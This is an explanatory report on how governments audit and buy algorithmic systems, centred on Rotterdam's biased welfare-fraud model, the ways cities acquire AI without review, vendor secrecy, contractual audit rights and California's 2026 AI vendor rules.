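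To measure the effect of one characteristic, such as speaking good Dutch, they made two copies of the data, one in which everybody spoke good Dutch and one in which nobody did, and ran both through the model.

| Subject | Court of Audit, 2021 | Journalists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Low literacy could lead to biased results | Poor Dutch made a person about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged |
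| Gender | Not in the summary | Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men |
| Combined characteristics | Not in the summary | A migrant mother was over five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man |
| Training data | Not in the summary | It included 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880 |
| Performance | The city did not evaluate whether algorithms beat older methods | Internal documents rated the model 50% better than picking people at random |

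Logs would not have been enough to show the full effect of gender. In the training data, women's scores averaged 0.01 higher than men's. When the journalists changed only gender, the gap grew to almost 0.02, so other differences between men and women had offset about half of the effect.

When the city picked recipients at random, it found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases. If the model was 50% better, it would have found a breach in about 32%. Out of 1,000 investigations, that is about 315 breaches instead of 210, with no breach found in the other 685 or so. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's results for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing." That seems a little harsh if the model found 105 more breaches, but it is a small gain for a system that also penalized people for their Dutch language skills.

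The auditors correctly identified language as a danger, but measuring its effect required running the model. Age affected the model's scores more than any other factor, but only someone with the training data could see how little of it covered young people.

Even the journalists couldn't tell whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men, because they never got the labels showing which people had broken the rules. Chicago's audit of gunshot alerts showed that outcomes are more useful than the model for counting mistakes.

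Lack of access doesn't fully explain why nobody measured the bias sooner. The Court of Audit's researchers are entitled to any municipal document they need and can ask outside parties with financial ties to the city for information, according to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's research manual, *Onderzoekshandboek*. The city had the model itself, and the code already included a bias test for gender, age, district and relationship status that the city never ran.

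Rotterdam accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations. Its governance plan of July 2021 provided for an algorithm expert, an advisory board and standard impact assessments (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021). The city also stopped using the model that year. A WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes this to the audit. The city told Lighthouse that it had changed the variables four times and its own assessments still found bias it could not remove. Both explanations may be true. A later audit requested by the council was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*.

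The model was therefore out of use well before anyone published measurements of its bias. The limited review came early enough to make a difference, but the thorough one didn't give the public its first full picture until six years after the model's launch, as The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) pointed out.

### How systems get in without review

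None of these levels of access helps if nobody sends the tool to a reviewer. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities, mostly technology and purchasing staff, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024. All seven cities used AI acquired from outside, and five could not build their own. The employees described several ways a tool can bypass the usual checks.

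The simplest reason bought systems are hard to examine is a low price. Cities let staff make small purchases at their own discretion, often with a city purchasing card, and in one city the limit was in the tens of thousands of dollars. A purchasing director explained that the limits use dollar value to sort projects by risk. That makes sense for office furniture but not for AI. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. If a caseworker used a cheap chatbot subscription to summarize benefit files, the tool could affect more people than an expensive accounting system.

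Free tools can go unreviewed. Some are trials or online services, and others are gifts from companies, foundations or universities. Palantir donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans. In another city, an employee used a free transcription program that could have passed residents' information to its maker. At least one of the seven cities closed this gap for donations by reviewing them like any other contract.

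A vendor can also add AI to software a city already has, through an update released years after officials reviewed the original product. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Other cities couldn't switch off new features in office software they depended on, and some vendors refused to let them opt out.

Cities can also adopt a contract that another government negotiated, which purchasing staff call piggybacking. They often don't reopen the terms, so any new AI clauses a city has written don't apply. Piggybacking could save work if the first government examined the product carefully. California is setting up a shared contract process for generative AI office tools, according to the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, and one good review there could serve many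 agencies.

But sharing a tool can also spread its faults. More than 100 Dutch municipalities used the same welfare-fraud scorecard over two decades, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. The scorecard was a spreadsheet and a script, which journalists eventually reconstructed. Its fraud indicators included driving a taxi and living in a poor neighborhood. Any one of those municipalities could have warned the others if it had known who they were. When members of the Dutch parliament asked about another supplier, Totta Data Lab, the minister did not know whether other municipalities used it (Tweede Kamer).

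Contractors also bring in tools, and New York's façade inspectors may do so without telling the buildings department. A city has no agreement with the maker of a contractor's tool, so it can't demand a test unless the contractor has agreed to one.

Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI reaches cities outside the formal tender process. That is plausible, but 19 interviews can't establish what share does. The researchers found the cities through their own contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. Staff also don't always know what AI their city has. One employee said the city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues said it had. A city could get a better figure by going through three months of purchasing-card statements and counting how much of the software had been through an AI review.

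### What vendors keep secret, and why

When a city does ask questions, the vendor may decline to answer. The employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused to complete a fact sheet or answer questions in a tender. Vendors also refused to share models and training data, and some would not say whether they would train on the city's data or how accurate the product was for different groups.

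Vendors have real reasons for secrecy. A list of inputs and their weights may be most of what a small company has to sell. Competitors can also get documents from a city's files through public records requests, a worry that vendors raised with Kuehnert and colleagues. A company that publishes its error rates may look worse than rivals that don't, even if its product is better.

The arguments for secrecy are strongest for the model itself and much weaker for test results. A competitor can't copy a product by learning that it wrongly flags 6% of men and 9% of women. The arguments also don't justify withholding everything from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, although such an agreement may mean the public sees only the auditor's conclusions.

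Governments argue instead that publishing the criteria would help people cheat. A Dutch campaign group, Bij Voorbaat Verdacht ("suspected from the outset"), filed a records request for the criteria used in SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare abuse and other violations. The ministry refused, arguing that lawbreakers would learn exactly which stored data to concentrate on, according to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*.

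This is a fair point about criteria that people can change, such as how they describe their living arrangements. But nobody can cheat by changing their age, which was the most important input in Rotterdam's model. A ministry could publish the characteristics that people can't change and share the rest only with auditors.

Documents can be hard to get even where no vendor objects. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) asked Dutch municipalities for records about their algorithms, and all but two missed the legal deadline for a decision. The group found the municipalities unprepared to share the documentation, so an outsider may not get even the lowest level of access.

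### Audit rights in contracts

A buyer has the most influence before signing. In one city in the interview study, the council required an AI review before any purchase. When a vendor told the city's technology chief that basic performance information was "proprietary," she rejected the product. In other cities, the people who ran AI reviews could not block a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor did not meet the city's standards.

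The GovAI Coalition, which produced the fact sheet, also offers a vendor agreement that cities can attach to a contract. The agreement requires the vendor to plan for AI incidents, fix them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit the system's performance. Most of the cities planned to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them.

Newer proposals go further. *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends that access increase with risk, from documents and logs up to the model's interfaces and data pipelines where feasible. It also recommends that contracts provide for updates, because a city that has tested one version knows little about the next. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) lists minimum terms, including independent audit rights, a log of outputs and how the city used them, and conditions for pausing the system or returning to an earlier version.

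There is little evidence that cities have used their audit rights. Johnson and colleagues describe cities that rejected products or did their own evaluations, but none that invoked an audit clause. Their interviews ended three months after the coalition launched its templates, so this may have changed. Employees also disagreed about who should test the systems. Several thought the vendor should, although vendors have little reason to report bad results.

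One city tested its gunshot detector using measures its own staff developed, because the vendor supplied no evaluations and no guidance on how to do them. A city can do the same with any tool whose outputs it can match with its own records.

Finding a fault this way is easier than fixing it. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied software that predicts which students won't finish their programs, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The researchers built their own model but worked under the limits a vendor's contract usually imposes, so they could not look inside it or retrain it. They then tried six ways of adjusting its results to make them fairer.

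The adjustments moved mistakes from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the gaps. Two of them favored groups that were already ahead, because the researchers' code identified disadvantaged groups by their size. A college could see its fairness statistics improve while struggling students still went without a call from an adviser. The study covers one college and simulated limits, but it suggests that a buyer needs the right to find faults and also the right to make the vendor fix them or to leave the contract.

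Measurement terms can also backfire, like the target in New York's gunshot contract that rewarded false alarms.

### California's new rules for vendors

On March 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which orders California's agencies to develop new standards for companies that sell AI to the state. Companies would have to explain their safeguards against illegal content, bias and civil rights violations, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026).

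The order is narrow. It gave two departments 120 days, until July 28, to recommend certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). The law firm Akin (2026) notes that the order does not tell agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts, so it would not by itself reopen the purchase of UI Fraud Detect. A certification in which a vendor describes its own safeguards could expose a company that has no policy on bias, but it can't show whether a policy works.

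California's later steps in 2026 mostly concern the companies that develop AI. In September, Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which sets up certification for independent organizations that assess AI for safety, and Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) set deadlines in May and December 2027 for putting them into effect. In November, a state report recommended mandatory standards for developers and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

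None of these steps gives a state agency the right to test a product it has bought. An agency that negotiates that right could still use the registry to look for an auditor.
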